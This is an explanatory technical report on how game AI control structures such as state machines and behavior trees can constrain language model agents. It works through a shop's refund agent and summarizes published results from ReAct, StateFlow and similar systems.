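# Game AI control architectures as templates for constraining language model agents

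## What game controllers and language model agents have in common

A control architecture is the part of a program's design that determines which action runs next. Video game developers mainly use three to control non-player characters. A finite state machine keeps a character in one of a fixed set of states, such as patrolling or attacking, and moves it between them along listed transitions. A behavior tree arranges behaviors as the branches of a tree, which the program repeatedly re-evaluates from the root. Goal-oriented action planning (GOAP) gives a character goals and actions and searches, while the game runs, for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) describes GOAP for the shooter F.E.A.R.

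Since about 2023, researchers and engineers have put large language models, the systems that generate the text in chatbots, inside these structures. A model connected to other software can issue refunds, edit files or send email, and it may do so too early, twice or without permission. A control structure from games can limit which actions the model can take and in what order, but a designer who lists the permitted steps in advance has to foresee the cases that will come up.

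### How games control their characters

A non-player character is a figure in a game that the program controls, such as an enemy soldier, an ally or a shopkeeper. Its controller, the part of the system that decides which action runs next, has to choose many times a second because the player can make a choice outdated at any moment by stepping behind a wall or climbing into a vehicle. In *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, Isla (2005), who programmed the shooter's AI, put the requirement at least 30 times a second, which leaves at most about 33 milliseconds for each round of decisions. The controller must also avoid what Isla called dithering, where a character flips rapidly between two actions.

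Studios use hand-written structures partly for speed, but mainly because a game character exists for the player's benefit. Dill (2013) argued in *What is Game AI?* that game AI has a single purpose, to let developers create a compelling experience, which is different from maximizing the character's success. According to Dill, players forgive a lot and invent elaborate explanations for simple behavior, but they do not forgive a character that walks into a wall or ignores someone shooting at it. Even a change of mind, which is ordinary in people, tends to look like a faulty algorithm in a game. Isla wanted an untrained observer to be able to guess what a character was doing and predict what it would do next. In his example, an enemy runs away because the player has drawn an energy sword, then turns and fights when cornered, and the player can follow the whole story.

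Designers need to direct how characters behave in each scene. Allies may need to hold a position until the player rescues them in one scene, then attack in the next. In Halo 2, designers did part of this with "styles", which are lists of allowed and disallowed behaviors. A defensive style ruled out charging and searching, while a noncombatant style allowed only idling and retreating. The code never evaluated a behavior that the current style excluded, however well it suited the situation. Isla thought styles were dangerous as well as powerful, because a careless one could leave a character with no behavior it could run. Designers therefore picked from a small library of styles that the lead designer and the AI programmer had both approved.

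### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. In a language model agent, a program calls the model repeatedly, runs the actions it selects and returns the results. The actions use tools, which are functions the program can run on request, such as a web search or a database query. The program also keeps a history of instructions, requests and results, and includes it in each call. In this cycle, called the agent loop, the model selects each action based on the history so far, and the order of actions is not fixed.

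The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which let a model alternate between reasoning and acting. At each step, the model has a context *c*, made up of every observation and action so far, and chooses its next action *a* with probability π(*a* | *c*). *ReAct* added free text, called thoughts, to the set of possible actions. A thought only adds to the context and doesn't affect the outside world. It can help with later choices, for instance by splitting a question into parts or noting that a search has failed.

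For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions on Wikipedia. One returned the first five sentences of a page, another found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" ended the task with an answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more passages, the model answered 27.4% correctly when it combined reasoning and acting, 25.7% when it only acted, and 29.4% when it only reasoned. On Fever, a test of checking claims, the combination scored highest of the three, at 60.9%. The gains were larger in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, and in a simulated web shop, where it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively.

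They also found that the model sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions and could not get out of the cycle, which matters for control. They counted this repetition as a reasoning error, a category that made up 47% of the HotpotQA failures they examined by hand. In one variant, they capped the number of steps at seven for HotpotQA and five for Fever, because more steps had not helped, and then switched to another method.

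Researchers disagree about whether the interleaved thoughts explain ReAct's performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces the performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to the worked examples in the prompt, which closely resembled the test problems. Small changes to those examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, disrupted the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as an explanation of why models plan well, but it matters much less for the loop as a way of organizing a program, which has long since spread beyond ReAct's prompts.

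Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described a current version used in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. When the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. The cycle stops when the model writes a message to the user instead. The model may make hundreds of tool calls before then, enough to overfill its context window (the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call), so the program replaces a long history with a shorter one. Bolin calls this program the harness. In this report, the term covers all the code and instructions around the model that determine what it sees, which actions it has and when it stops.

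Loops of this kind are the most common design in the only available count. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) classified 42 of 70 open-source agent projects (60%) as agent loops. Projects in this category make one model call per step, let the model infer each action from its context, and have no explicit data structure for scheduling. The figure is rough. Wei acknowledges that the choice of projects was subjective, the appendix gives the agent-loop total as 41, and eight projects on the agent-loop list also appear under a second category. Wei's table of representative projects lists Codex as a state machine, although Bolin describes an agent loop at its core. Wei estimated that reclassifying the borderline projects would change any category's share by up to 10 percentage points without changing the ranking, so the loop's first place seems more reliable than the exact percentage.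 The loop is probably popular because it is simple to build, with Wei estimating that a basic version takes 300 to 500 lines of code.

### A refund agent

Consider an online shop that uses a language model agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes in, and the agent has five things to do:

1. Find the order.
2. Check whether the order is eligible for a refund.
3. If the amount is above a set limit, obtain approval from a member of staff.
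4. Issue the refund.
5. Notify the customer of the outcome.

The agent has one tool for each step. If the order does not exist, is not eligible or is not approved, the agent skips the refund and sends the notification.

The job is small, but it has the features that justify control. One action moves money and is hard to reverse. Some steps depend on others, and one applies only in certain cases. The customer can write anything, which is harder to handle than a game controller's usual input, because a studio builds both the character and the world it reacts to. The agent has more time, though, since it chooses again when a tool returns a result and doesn't have to decide 30 times a second.

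### Three decisions

Every controller, whether it runs a soldier in a game or an agent that processes refunds, has to determine which actions are available, which one to take next, and when the task is over. A designer can make each of these decisions in advance or leave it to the model at run time.

In Halo 2, the designers' styles determined which behaviors were available. ReAct fixed the three Wikipedia actions and, in the capped variant, a maximum number of steps, while the model decided the order and when to finish. Codex divides the work in much the same way. A refund agent built as a plain loop would have all five tools available from the first call. It could issue the refund before looking up the order, and its task would end whenever it wrote a closing message, even if it had never notified the customer. Wei makes the same point with a coding example, in which the rule that tests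 come after a change exists only in the agent loop's context and no structural guard stops the model from reversing the order.

Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents. In workflows, models and tools follow code paths that a programmer wrote in advance, while in agents the model directs its own process. The distinction is useful, but refunds appear in the guide's examples of both. One workflow sorts incoming messages, including refund requests, and sends each kind down its own path, while more open-ended support agents can issue refunds. Treating the three decisions separately allows for mixtures. For instance, a shop might let the model choose the order of the lookups while program code determines when a refund is available and when the case can close.

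The authored structure of a system consists of the states, branches, goals or action rules that a human designer wrote in advance. How strictly this structure constrains the model depends on where the designer puts it.

### Enforced and prompted constraints

The shop can instruct the model to get approval for large refunds. This is a prompted constraint, which exists only as text and which the model may fail to follow. Or the shop can write code that rejects a large refund unless the shop's records contain an approval. This is an enforced constraint, which applies whatever the model outputs. If the code instead accepts the model's statement that somebody approved the refund, the constraint is only a prompted one.

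*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's policy, π(*a* | *h*), as a function from the history *h* to a probability distribution over actions, and the environment as what fixes the set of permissible actions. Here, *A*(*h*) is the set of actions that the code will accept after history *h*. A better prompt changes π but not *A*(*h*). It may make an unapproved refund very unlikely, but the code would still accept one. An enforced constraint removes the refund from *A*(*h*), so the code rejects it however probable π makes it.

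Real systems use both kinds together. Codex runs its shell tool, through which the model executes commands on the user's computer, inside a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. The harness also gives the model a written description of the sandbox and instructions on when to ask the user for permission. This text helps the model avoid attempting actions that the sandbox would block, and the sandbox still applies if the model ignores the text. But the sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Bolin notes that tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

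### Predictability, flexibility and open tasks

Predictability here means how far one can state in advance which sequences of actions are possible. With five tools and a cap of ten calls, a plain loop allows the refund agent 5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁰ sequences, a little over 12 million, even ignoring which order or amount the model enters. If each step runs at most once, the shop's procedure allows five: one for a missing order, one for an ineligible order, one for a small refund, and two for a large request, which staff either approve or refuse.

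A capable model would follow one of those five nearly every time, and most of the 12 million will never occur. The count still matters to anyone who must guarantee that a certain sequence *cannot* happen, because past good behavior shows only that the sequence is rare.

Flexibility is the range of situations in which the agent can still succeed. Suppose a customer gives the wrong order number but mentions the product and the delivery date. A model in a loop might try several searches and find the order. A controller that permits only the five sequences would report that the order does not exist, unless its designer had added a path for this case.

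Game developers face a similar trade-off. Dill describes it as one between authorial control and reactivity, the ability to respond to the details of the moment, and places popular architectures at different points between the two. He adds that an author can have both by controlling how a character evaluates its situation instead of dictating what it does, but must then think through the indirect effects of every change. For language models, Anthropic recommends workflows for predictability and consistency on well-defined tasks, and agents where a system needs flexibility. It also warns that an agent's autonomy raises costs and lets errors compound.

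The trade-off is mildest when the designer can foresee the whole task, as with an ordinary refund. It is severe for an open task, meaning one whose situations, useful actions or test of success the designer cannot specify in advance. "Investigate the outage and fix whatever is broken", one of Wei's examples, is open because the right repair depends on a diagnosis nobody has made yet. A task can also be open in only one of these respects. For example, a shop may know exactly what counts as a correct refund but have no list of the ways customers will describe what went wrong.

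## Finite state machines, and language models run inside them

A finite state machine leaves fewer decisions to runtime than the other two game structures. The designer lists the system's possible states and the transitions between them, and the program follows that list. This is the most direct way to stop a language model agent from issuing a refund before anyone has looked up the order.

### The formal definition

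A finite state machine has five parts:

- *S*, a finite set of states
- Σ, a finite set of inputs
- δ: *S* × Σ → *S*, the transition function, which gives the next state for each pair of current state and input
- *s*₀, the start state, which belongs to *S*
- *F*, the set of final states, which is a subset of *S*

The machine begins in *s*₀. When it receives an input σ in state *s*, it moves to δ(*s*, σ). The textbook version, called an acceptor, reads a string of symbols and accepts it if it finishes in a final state. A controller also has to act, so *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early system for running a language model inside a state machine, starts from a transducer, which adds a set of outputs and a function that determines which output to produce. The outputs start animations in a game and call a tool or the model in an agent.

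The next state depends only on the current state and the input. The machine has no other memory, so if an earlier event should affect a later choice, the designer needs a separate state to record it.

### The refund agent as a state machine

The refund procedure needs one state for each of its five steps and a final state, Closed. It starts in Find order.

| State | Result | Next state |
|---|---|---|
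| Find order | Order found | Check eligibility |
| Find order | No such order | Notify customer |
| Check eligibility | Not eligible | Notify customer |
| Check eligibility | Eligible, within the limit | Issue refund |
| Check eligibility | Eligible, above the limit | Get approval |
| Get approval | Approved | Issue refund |
| Get approval | Refused | Notify customer |
| Issue refund | Refund issued | Notify customer |
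| Notify customer | Message sent | Closed |

Strictly, δ needs a value for every pair of state and input, which makes 54 pairs for six states and nine results. Designers usually list only the pairs they expect, and the program ignores or rejects the rest.

The five routes from Find order to Closed match the five sequences that the shop's procedure allows. Only two transitions lead into Issue refund, and both require an eligible order. After issuing a refund, the machine can't return to that state, so it can't pay twice in one case. This holds only if the results come from the shop's own records, not from the model's statements.

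The model does less than in a plain loop. It identifies the order from the customer's message and writes the notification at the end. Ordinary code can run the other three states, so a simple case may take only two model calls. The table also has gaps. For instance, the machine gets stuck in Issue refund if the payment service doesn't respond, so the designer has to add a state for failed payments.

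### Why large machines become hard to maintain

A machine with *n* states has *n*(*n* − 1) possible transitions, because each state can lead to any of the other *n* − 1. The refund machine has six states and uses nine of its 30 possible transitions. Suppose the shop adds six more states, for asking the customer a question, offering an exchange, refunding part of an order, investigating suspected fraud, retrying a failed payment and handing the case to staff. The machine would then have 132 possible transitions. The shop won't need most of them, but the designer has to consider them all, because any existing state might have to lead to a new one. A thirteenth state would add another 24.

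When a finite state machine has to handle interruptions, more of its possible transitions quickly become necessary. *EP 6.2* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008) gives the example of a game character who answers the telephone. The basic machine needs only a few states, such as saying hello, talking, and calling a sister to the phone. Then the game's author adds caller ID, call waiting, a fire in the building, and a visitor who is already talking to the character. When a second call ends, the character has to return to the first one instead of hanging up. During a fire, the character should ask every caller for help. Each addition is easy to describe, but it changes the connections between states that already worked.

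Robots need the same kind of interruption. Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* that a machine which only runs a robot's actions in order cannot react to a disturbance, and can recover only by returning to the beginning. The designer can fix this by connecting every state to every other, or more simply by adding a selector state, which inspects the situation after a failure and chooses where to resume. With a selector, 12 working states need 24 transitions for recovery, one in and one out for each, instead of 132. The difficult part is then designing the selector, which needs a test for when to enter each state.

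Halo's developers ran into this growth in practice. According to Isla's *Building a Better Battle*, mission designers on Halo 2 had a tool for building state machines that moved squads of enemies from task to task, for example back to a fallback point when fewer than 75% of them were alive. A battle around three generators, each with a forward position, a fallback and a last stand, has nine tasks and so up to 72 transitions. Isla attributed the *n*² growth to explicit transitions. Halo 3 had larger battles with more characters and more avenues of attack, so his team replaced explicit transitions with a tree of prioritized tasks, each with its own conditions for being active. Each new task then needed only one description, however many already existed, which Isla put at order *n* complexity, at least conceptually. In return, designers accepted less direct control.

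Orkin described the problems state machines caused in No One Lives Forever 2, a spy shooter he worked on before F.E.A.R. Characters had several goals that competed for control, and each goal contained its own state machine. Developers could not separate a goal from the way of achieving it, so every difference between character types added another branch. Only the game's unfit policemen stopped to catch their breath during a chase, but the Chase machine still needed a branch to check whether the character was out of breath. Late in development, the team decided that characters should turn on the lights when they entered a dark room, and had to revisit the machine inside every goal to add this. Orkin wrote that over two years the machines became bloated, unmanageable and a risk to the project's stability.

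Splitting the machine by goal also meant that the separate machines did not share information. Only the Work machine recorded that a character was sitting at a desk. If the player shot him, he finished his task, got up and put the chair away before he collapsed, because each machine had to return the character to a default position before another could take over. Wardrip-Fruin argues that the split was itself an attempt to manage complexity. Adding states to the Work machine could have fixed the death at the desk, but doing this everywhere would have brought back the complexity that the split had reduced. In F.E.A.R., Orkin kept a state machine with three states and moved the transition logic into a planner.

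### Hierarchical machines

The usual remedy is to group states inside larger ones. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a hierarchical state machine by adding a function *h*: *S* → *S* that gives each state's parent. When a state is active, its parents are active too, and any transition from a parent also applies to its children.

In the refund machine, the designer could put Find order, Check eligibility and Get approval inside a parent state called Before payment. If the customer withdraws the request, a single transition from Before payment to Notify customer covers all three. Issue refund stays outside the group, because by then the refund may already have been sent. A new check added inside Before payment would inherit this transition.

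Hierarchy removes repeated transitions, but the designer still has to decide which states to group. Iovino and colleagues note that people often build the hierarchy by hand and that states remain hard to add or remove, so the maintenance problem can move to the inner layers. Reactive hierarchical machines also often end up fully connected.

Overlapping activities cause a different kind of growth in the number of states. If the six-state refund machine runs alongside a four-state machine that answers the customer's side questions, a single flat machine for both may need 6 × 4 = 24 states, one for each pair of states.

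### How StateFlow works

StateFlow put a language model inside a flat machine. Wu and colleagues defined the machine by six components, ⟨*S*, *s*₀, *F*, δ, Γ, Ω⟩. The states, start state and final states are as before. Γ is the set of possible messages, which can be fixed prompts, model replies or tool results. The history, Γ\*, is the list of messages so far. Ω is a set of output functions, each of which produces one new message from the whole history.

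The transition function is δ: *S* × Γ\* → *S*, so it takes the history as input, where the textbook version takes a single symbol. The number of states is still finite, but a transition can depend on anything that has happened since the start. This makes machines easier to write, because states don't have to record what the history already contains, but harder to check, because a state diagram no longer shows everything that affects a transition.

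A run goes as follows:

1. The program adds the task to the history and enters the start state.
2. It runs that state's output functions in order and adds each result to the history. A typical state sends the model an instruction, then executes the command in the reply.
3. It applies δ to the current state and the history to get the next state.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a final state or the maximum number of transitions, then returns the state and the history.

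StateFlow determines transitions in two ways. Code can look for a particular string, such as "Error", in a tool's output. Where the text varies too much for this, the program can call a model to check, for example, whether the problem is solved.

Wu and colleagues illustrated the method with a task in which the model answers questions by querying a database in the language SQL. They began from a worked example in an existing ReAct prompt. In that example, the model guesses a table name, gets an error, lists the tables, inspects the right one and writes a correct query. They moved the exploration to the front and turned the procedure into six states:

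- **Init** lists the tables. Code always runs this command.
- **Observe** asks the model to inspect the columns of relevant tables.
- **Solve** asks for a query that answers the question.
- **Verify** asks the model to check the output, then submit the query or revise it.
- **Error** asks the model to read the error message and either fix the query or inspect another table.
- **End** is the final state.

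A failed command in any of the four middle states sends the machine to Error. From Solve, Verify or Error, a successful inspection of a table leads to Solve and a successful query leads to Verify. Submitting leads to End. Error works much like the selector in a robot's machine, since it handles failures from several other states.

Code applies these transition rules, but the model strongly influences the outcome because it writes the commands whose results the rules test. In Verify, it also judges whether the answer is right. The kind of command expected in each state is a prompted constraint. The prompt for Observe, for instance, asks for a single command that inspects a table. The code decides which instructions the model sees next, which is a weaker constraint than restricting what it can do.

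### What StateFlow achieved

Wu and colleagues tested the SQL machine on 1,034 tasks, with at most 10 interactions per task. They compared it with ReAct and with Plan & Solve, which has the model write a plan and then carry it out. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions are from late 2023 and have long been superseded. The costs are for model calls across all 1,034 tasks.

| Method | GPT-3.5 success | GPT-3.5 cost | GPT-4 success | GPT-4 cost |
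|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan & Solve | 47.68% | $2.38 | 56.19% | $44.70 |
| ReAct | 50.68% | $17.70 | 60.16% | $147 |
| ReAct with rewritten examples | 57.74% | $18.10 | 57.93% | $141 |
| StateFlow | 63.73% | $3.82 | 69.34% | $36 |

Wu and colleagues also tested ReAct with a prompt whose examples began by listing the tables, as StateFlow does. With GPT-3.5, this closed about half of StateFlow's 13-point lead, so much of the benefit came from a better procedure, which a prompt can describe. With GPT-4, the new prompt did slightly worse than the original, which StateFlow beat by 9 points.

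The savings came mostly from shorter prompts. With GPT-3.5, StateFlow and ReAct took almost the same number of turns (5.67 and 5.58). But ReAct sent a prompt of 2,043 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) with every call, while StateFlow's longest instruction had about 400. Dividing a task into states makes it easy to keep instructions short, but there are other ways to do that, and Plan & Solve was even cheaper than StateFlow with GPT-3.5.

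Wu and colleagues also removed one state at a time, again with GPT-3.5. Without Observe, in which the model looks at the tables before answering, success fell from 63.73% to 57.83%, and the share of commands that failed rose from 6.8% to 17%. Without Error, which handles recovery from errors, success fell to 58.80%. Removing Verify, in which the model checks its own answer, lowered success by only 1.45 percentage points, about 15 tasks, and made the system slightly cheaper.

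In ALFWorld, a different state machine raised GPT-3.5's success rate from ReAct's 55.5% to 83.3%, at well under half the cost. Of the 21 failed runs that Wu and colleagues classified, 15 ended in Pick, the state for finding and taking an object. The model hallucinated objects, took the wrong ones, or went back and forth between two places. The machine couldn't prevent this repetition because it happened inside one state. Using separate states for finding and taking raised the success rate to 88.8%.

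Results still depended heavily on the model. In single runs on ALFWorld, StateFlow succeeded on 6% of tasks with Mistral-7b, 62.7% with Llama3-8b and 94% with Llama3-70b. The state machine improved a capable model's procedure, but it couldn't compensate for a model that failed at the individual steps.

### Models that choose among listed transitions

StateFlow's rules mostly tested the result of the last command. SHERPA uses a separate component, called the policy, to choose transitions, and the policy can be a set of rules or a language model. A model acting as the policy receives a description of the current state, the recent history and the available transitions, and picks a transition. Transitions can have guard conditions, tests that must pass before the transition becomes available. If only one transition is available, the program takes it without calling the model. *Separable Pathways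 for Causal Reasoning* (2026) observes that agents built on state machines normally have their states fixed before the task begins, but SHERPA stores the machine as data that a program could alter during a run.

One of its machines answers questions about a scene described in text. A model first classifies the question. If the question asks for a number, the model extracts the matching objects and ordinary code counts them. The machine therefore puts the prompts in order and also moves counting, which models often got wrong, to a program that does it correctly.

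Chen and colleagues compared such machines with direct prompting on three tasks, using five models for each. The machines scored higher in 12 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. The average gain across all five models was 2.4 percentage points in writing code, 6.6 in naming the classes for a software design, and 1.1 in answering questions about scenes. The paper reports larger average gains for code and questions, 3.25 and 2.56, but these match its own results only if the models that didn't improve are left out. Both losses were with GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test. Chen and colleagues suspect that larger models could already do these tasks without help, but they also developed the machines on smaller models, which may have given the smaller models an advantage.

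The design of the state machine affected how many model calls it made. A coding machine that wrote its tests once and reused them made about half as many calls as one that wrote new tests after every failed attempt, and it performed about as well.

*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes a research assistant for photonics (the technology of light) that divides the decision differently. Models judge whether a question is relevant and how confidently the system can answer it, and fixed rules turn these judgements into transitions. Low confidence leads to a search and another evaluation. After five unsuccessful attempts, the program leaves the loop and tells the user that it couldn't reach high confidence, so a model that misjudges its confidence can't keep the search going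 forever.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a state machine for much longer work. Its agent builds engineering simulations step by step, for example to calculate the stress in a loaded shell. In the GENERATION state, the model writes a script for the step. In VERIFICATION, it runs the script on a temporary copy of the simulation and checks the result. If the check passes, the agent adds the step to the saved simulation. If it fails, the agent enters REFINEMENT and then returns to VERIFICATION. The model can also enter ASK_HUMAN from VERIFICATION when it is uncertain, faces an important decision or has failed too many times. A fifth state, EXCEPTION, pauses the work if the agent itself fails.

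The model decides when to move by naming the next state, and the harness rejects any state that isn't on the current state's list. The harness also limits some tools by state, so the model can search the software's documentation only during VERIFICATION. But the model still judges much of what happens in VERIFICATION, for example by looking at an image of the simulation, so the state machine ensures that a check takes place but not that the check is good.

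MarkovSim also uses transitions to control how much text the model reads. On each new entry to GENERATION, VERIFICATION or REFINEMENT, the harness discards the conversation and builds a fresh context from saved files. This context started at about 11,000 tokens and stayed below 55,000 in every run, including one with 1,144 model calls. Earlier attempts stay on disk, where the model can look them up.

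Lei and colleagues ran six benchmark problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published answer. The agent stopped for review 134 times and received 27 corrections, all about what the simulation should represent rather than how to operate the software. However, the reviewer was a stronger AI model than the one doing the work, so the test doesn't show how the arrangement would work with human engineers. The test also had no comparison system, so it's unclear how much the state machine contributed. In one of the two failed runs, the answer had the right size but the wrong sign, and it passed both the agent's checks and the review.

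### Machines that exist only in the prompt

A designer can also describe the states in text and leave the model to follow them. *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* (Qi, Ni and colleagues, 2025) does this for the strategy game StarCraft II. Its prompt describes tactical states such as "aggressive" and "defensive", when to change between them, and what to do in each. The conditions for changing state can be loose, such as resources passing some threshold, because the model interprets them.

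At each decision, the model receives the current observation, the prompt and the last stored strategy, and outputs a state and actions. Code extracts the strategy from the reply and stores it for the next decision, but doesn't check whether the described state machine allows the change of state. The model therefore determines every transition.

With DeepSeek-V3, the agent won 80% of games against the built-in opponent at level 6 and 60% at level 7, the hardest tested, while the baseline won none at either level. Qi and colleagues also found that advanced units made up 40.2% of the agent's army after seven minutes, against 19.6% of the baseline's. The new agent had both the state machine prompt and the memory, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it does show that a prompted machine can improve play considerably. In a game, an occasional illegal transition does little harm,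 and Qi and colleagues value the model's freedom to interpret the rules.

Mistakes can do more harm in customer service. *Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) writes support procedures for online sellers as indented text, much like the shop's refund procedure. A model reads the procedure and the history and names the next action. The program then picks the most similar action from a fixed list, so the model can't invent an action, but it can choose a listed one at the wrong time. Code ends the conversation if the same action repeats more than twice. In 220 synthetic conversations with 1,221 steps, GPT-3.5 chose the right step 56.5% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 97.8%. GPT-4o-mini still got about 27 steps wrong, and in a refund system any of them could be a payment without approval.

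Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared prompted and enforced versions of the same structure. Their agent handled projects in which some steps depended on others, and the user could cancel steps or ask for them again. With Qwen3-235B and no reasoning before each turn, the agent completed 38% of projects without any error when it had only the conversation, and 55% when it also saw an accurate checklist. The share was 84% when a state machine's output showed at each turn whether the requested step was allowed, blocked, cancelled or already done, and 98% when the system also had a gate that rejected actions the state didn't allow.

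In one test case, which closely resembles a duplicate refund, the user mentions a finished step again without asking for it to be redone. The agent with the checklist acknowledged that the step was done and then did it again. The agent with turn-by-turn instructions and the agent behind the gate both got it right, and the gate didn't need to intervene.

The gap between instructions and enforcement shrank as the model improved. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each turn, their results no longer differed significantly. Enforcement also depends on recognizing the situation correctly. PM-Bench tests whether an agent notices from free text that a task is due. On this test, a smaller model did best when it was shown the record, and enforcing an automated judgement about what was due made it do worse than it did with the conversation alone.

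## Behavior trees, and language models as their nodes

In a state machine, every state lists the states that can follow it, so adding one state can mean editing many others. In a behavior tree, each behavior instead returns whether it succeeded, failed or is still running, and the nodes above it use this result to determine what runs next. The program also re-evaluates the tree from the top many times during a task, so a change in the situation can interrupt the current behavior. This works well when a test takes little computation, such as checking whether a soldier can see the player, but less well when the test is a call to a language model, which can take seconds, costs money and may give a different answer next time.

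### Ticks and return values

Game studios developed behavior trees to make their characters' control code more modular, and roboticists later adopted them. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) gives the standard definition. The leaves of the tree are actions and conditions, and the inner nodes control which leaves run. The program sends a signal called a tick to the root at a set frequency, and the root passes it to its children. A node runs only when it receives a tick, and it immediately returns Success, Failure or Running to its parent. Running means the node has started but not finished.

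| Node | What it does | Success | Failure | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Ticks its children in order | All succeed | One fails | One is running |
| Fallback (selector) | Ticks its children in order | One succeeds | All fail | One is running |
| Parallel | Ticks all *N* children | At least *M* succeed | More than *N* − *M* fail | Otherwise |
| Decorator | Modifies its only child | Depends on its rule | Depends on its rule | Depends on its rule |
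| Action | Runs a command | Command completed | Completion impossible | Command under way |
| Condition | Tests a statement | True | False | Never |

A sequence works like an "and" that stops early. It returns the value of the first child that doesn't succeed, without ticking the children after it. A fallback works like an "or" and returns the value of the first child that doesn't fail. The designer sets the number of children, *M*, that must succeed in a parallel node, and the node fails once that is no longer possible. Typical decorators swap Success and Failure, give up after a number of failed attempts, or stop a child that has run for too long.

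*On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021) specifies that, while one child is running, a sequence or fallback ticks the children before the running one again on every new tick. Colledanchise and Ögren give the example of a robot that finds a ball, approaches it, grasps it and takes it to a bin. If somebody takes the ball from the robot's hand and puts it on the floor, the condition "Ball close" fails on the next tick. The robot then switches from "Approach bin" to "Approach ball", even though the designer wrote no transition between them, because the tick goes to "Approach ball" and no longer reaches "Approach bin".

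### The refund agent as a behavior tree

The shop's refund procedure fits into one small tree. The program ticks children from top to bottom.

```
Sequence: Handle request
    Fallback: Settle request
        Condition: Outcome recorded?
        Sequence: Pay
            Fallback: Identify order
                Condition: Order identified?
                Action: Find order
            Condition: Order eligible?
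            Fallback: Authorize
                Condition: Amount within the limit?
                Condition: Approval recorded?
                Action: Ask staff for approval
            Action: Issue refund
        Action: Record "no refund"
    Action: Notify customer
```

As in the state machine, the model works only in the Find order and Notify customer leaves, and ordinary code runs the others using the shop's records.

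Suppose a customer wants a $400 refund, the limit is $100, and an earlier tick has already identified the order. The table compares a tick before staff approve the refund with the first tick after they approve it.

| Leaf | Approval missing | Approval arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome recorded? | Failure | Failure |
| Order identified? | Success | Success |
| Find order | No tick | No tick |
| Order eligible? | Success | Success |
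| Amount within the limit? | Failure | Failure |
| Approval recorded? | Failure | Success |
| Ask staff for approval | Running | No tick |
| Issue refund | No tick | Success |
| Record "no refund" | No tick | No tick |
| Notify customer | No tick | Success |

In the tick without approval, both conditions under Authorize fail, so the fallback ticks the action, which sends staff a request and returns Running. Authorize, Pay, Settle request and the root also return Running, and the tick ends before it reaches Issue refund. Later ticks do the same, except that the action waits instead of sending another request. Once the approval is in the records, Authorize succeeds at its second condition. Issue refund then pays the customer, records the outcome and returns Success, and the same tick continues to Notify customer.

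The condition at the top, "Outcome recorded?", prevents a double payment, even though it fails in both ticks. If the model is still writing the message, Notify customer returns Running and the next tick starts from the root. Without the condition, that tick would pass through Pay and issue a second refund. The state machine avoided this because it had no transition back to Issue refund. A tree built from these basic nodes doesn't store a current position, so the designer has to record progress somewhere and test for it.

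In return, the tree rechecks everything it depends on. If the customer's bank reverses the charge while staff are considering the request, "Order eligible?" fails on the next tick, and the agent records that no refund is due. The state machine would have stayed in Get approval unless its designer had added a transition for this case. Similarly, one condition at the start of Pay, "Request still open?", handles a customer's withdrawal for every step under Pay.

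The three return values can be too coarse, though. If the payment service is down, Issue refund returns Failure, and so does Pay. Settle request then runs its last child, which tells the customer that no refund is due. The fallback receives Failure for both a technical fault and an ineligible order, so the designer needs a separate branch that hands failed payments to staff.

### How Halo 2 chose between 50 behaviors

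Halo 2 is a larger example, with a core structure that Isla put at about 50 behaviors. The same behavior could appear in several places, so the structure was not strictly a tree.

Isla listed four areas where complexity causes problems: coherence (which includes avoiding dithering), transparency to the player, run-time and mental bandwidth. The first three are also among his requirements for a game controller. Mental bandwidth matters because developers who can no longer reason about the system lose control of it.

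Many earlier systems had each behavior return a number for how relevant it was, and ran the one with the highest number. Isla wrote that tuning these numbers is feasible for two or three behaviors but almost impossible for twenty or more, especially when designers want a specific rule, such as that a character should fight its target unless the player drives up in a vehicle, in which case it should get in. Halo 2 therefore made relevancy a yes-or-no test.

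When relevance is yes or no, a parent needs another way to choose between several relevant children. Halo 2 had a few standard schemes, including running the children in order and choosing one at random, but the prioritized list was by far the most common. The parent goes down the list and runs the first relevant behavior, and one higher up can interrupt it on a later tick. This scheme is a fallback node with a condition in front of each child.

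A fixed list can't express the vehicle rule, because fighting normally comes before getting into a vehicle. Bungie, the studio that made the game, solved this with impulses. An impulse has its own yes-or-no test, but it only points to a behavior elsewhere in the structure. The list for the vehicle rule has three entries:

1. An impulse that is relevant when the player is in a vehicle, and points to "enter vehicle"
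2. Fight
3. Enter vehicle

The exception is now a separate line that a developer can read, instead of an effect of carefully tuned numbers. Impulses can also redirect a character to another branch. For example, a character that takes heavy damage while fighting can switch to the self-preservation branch higher in the tree.

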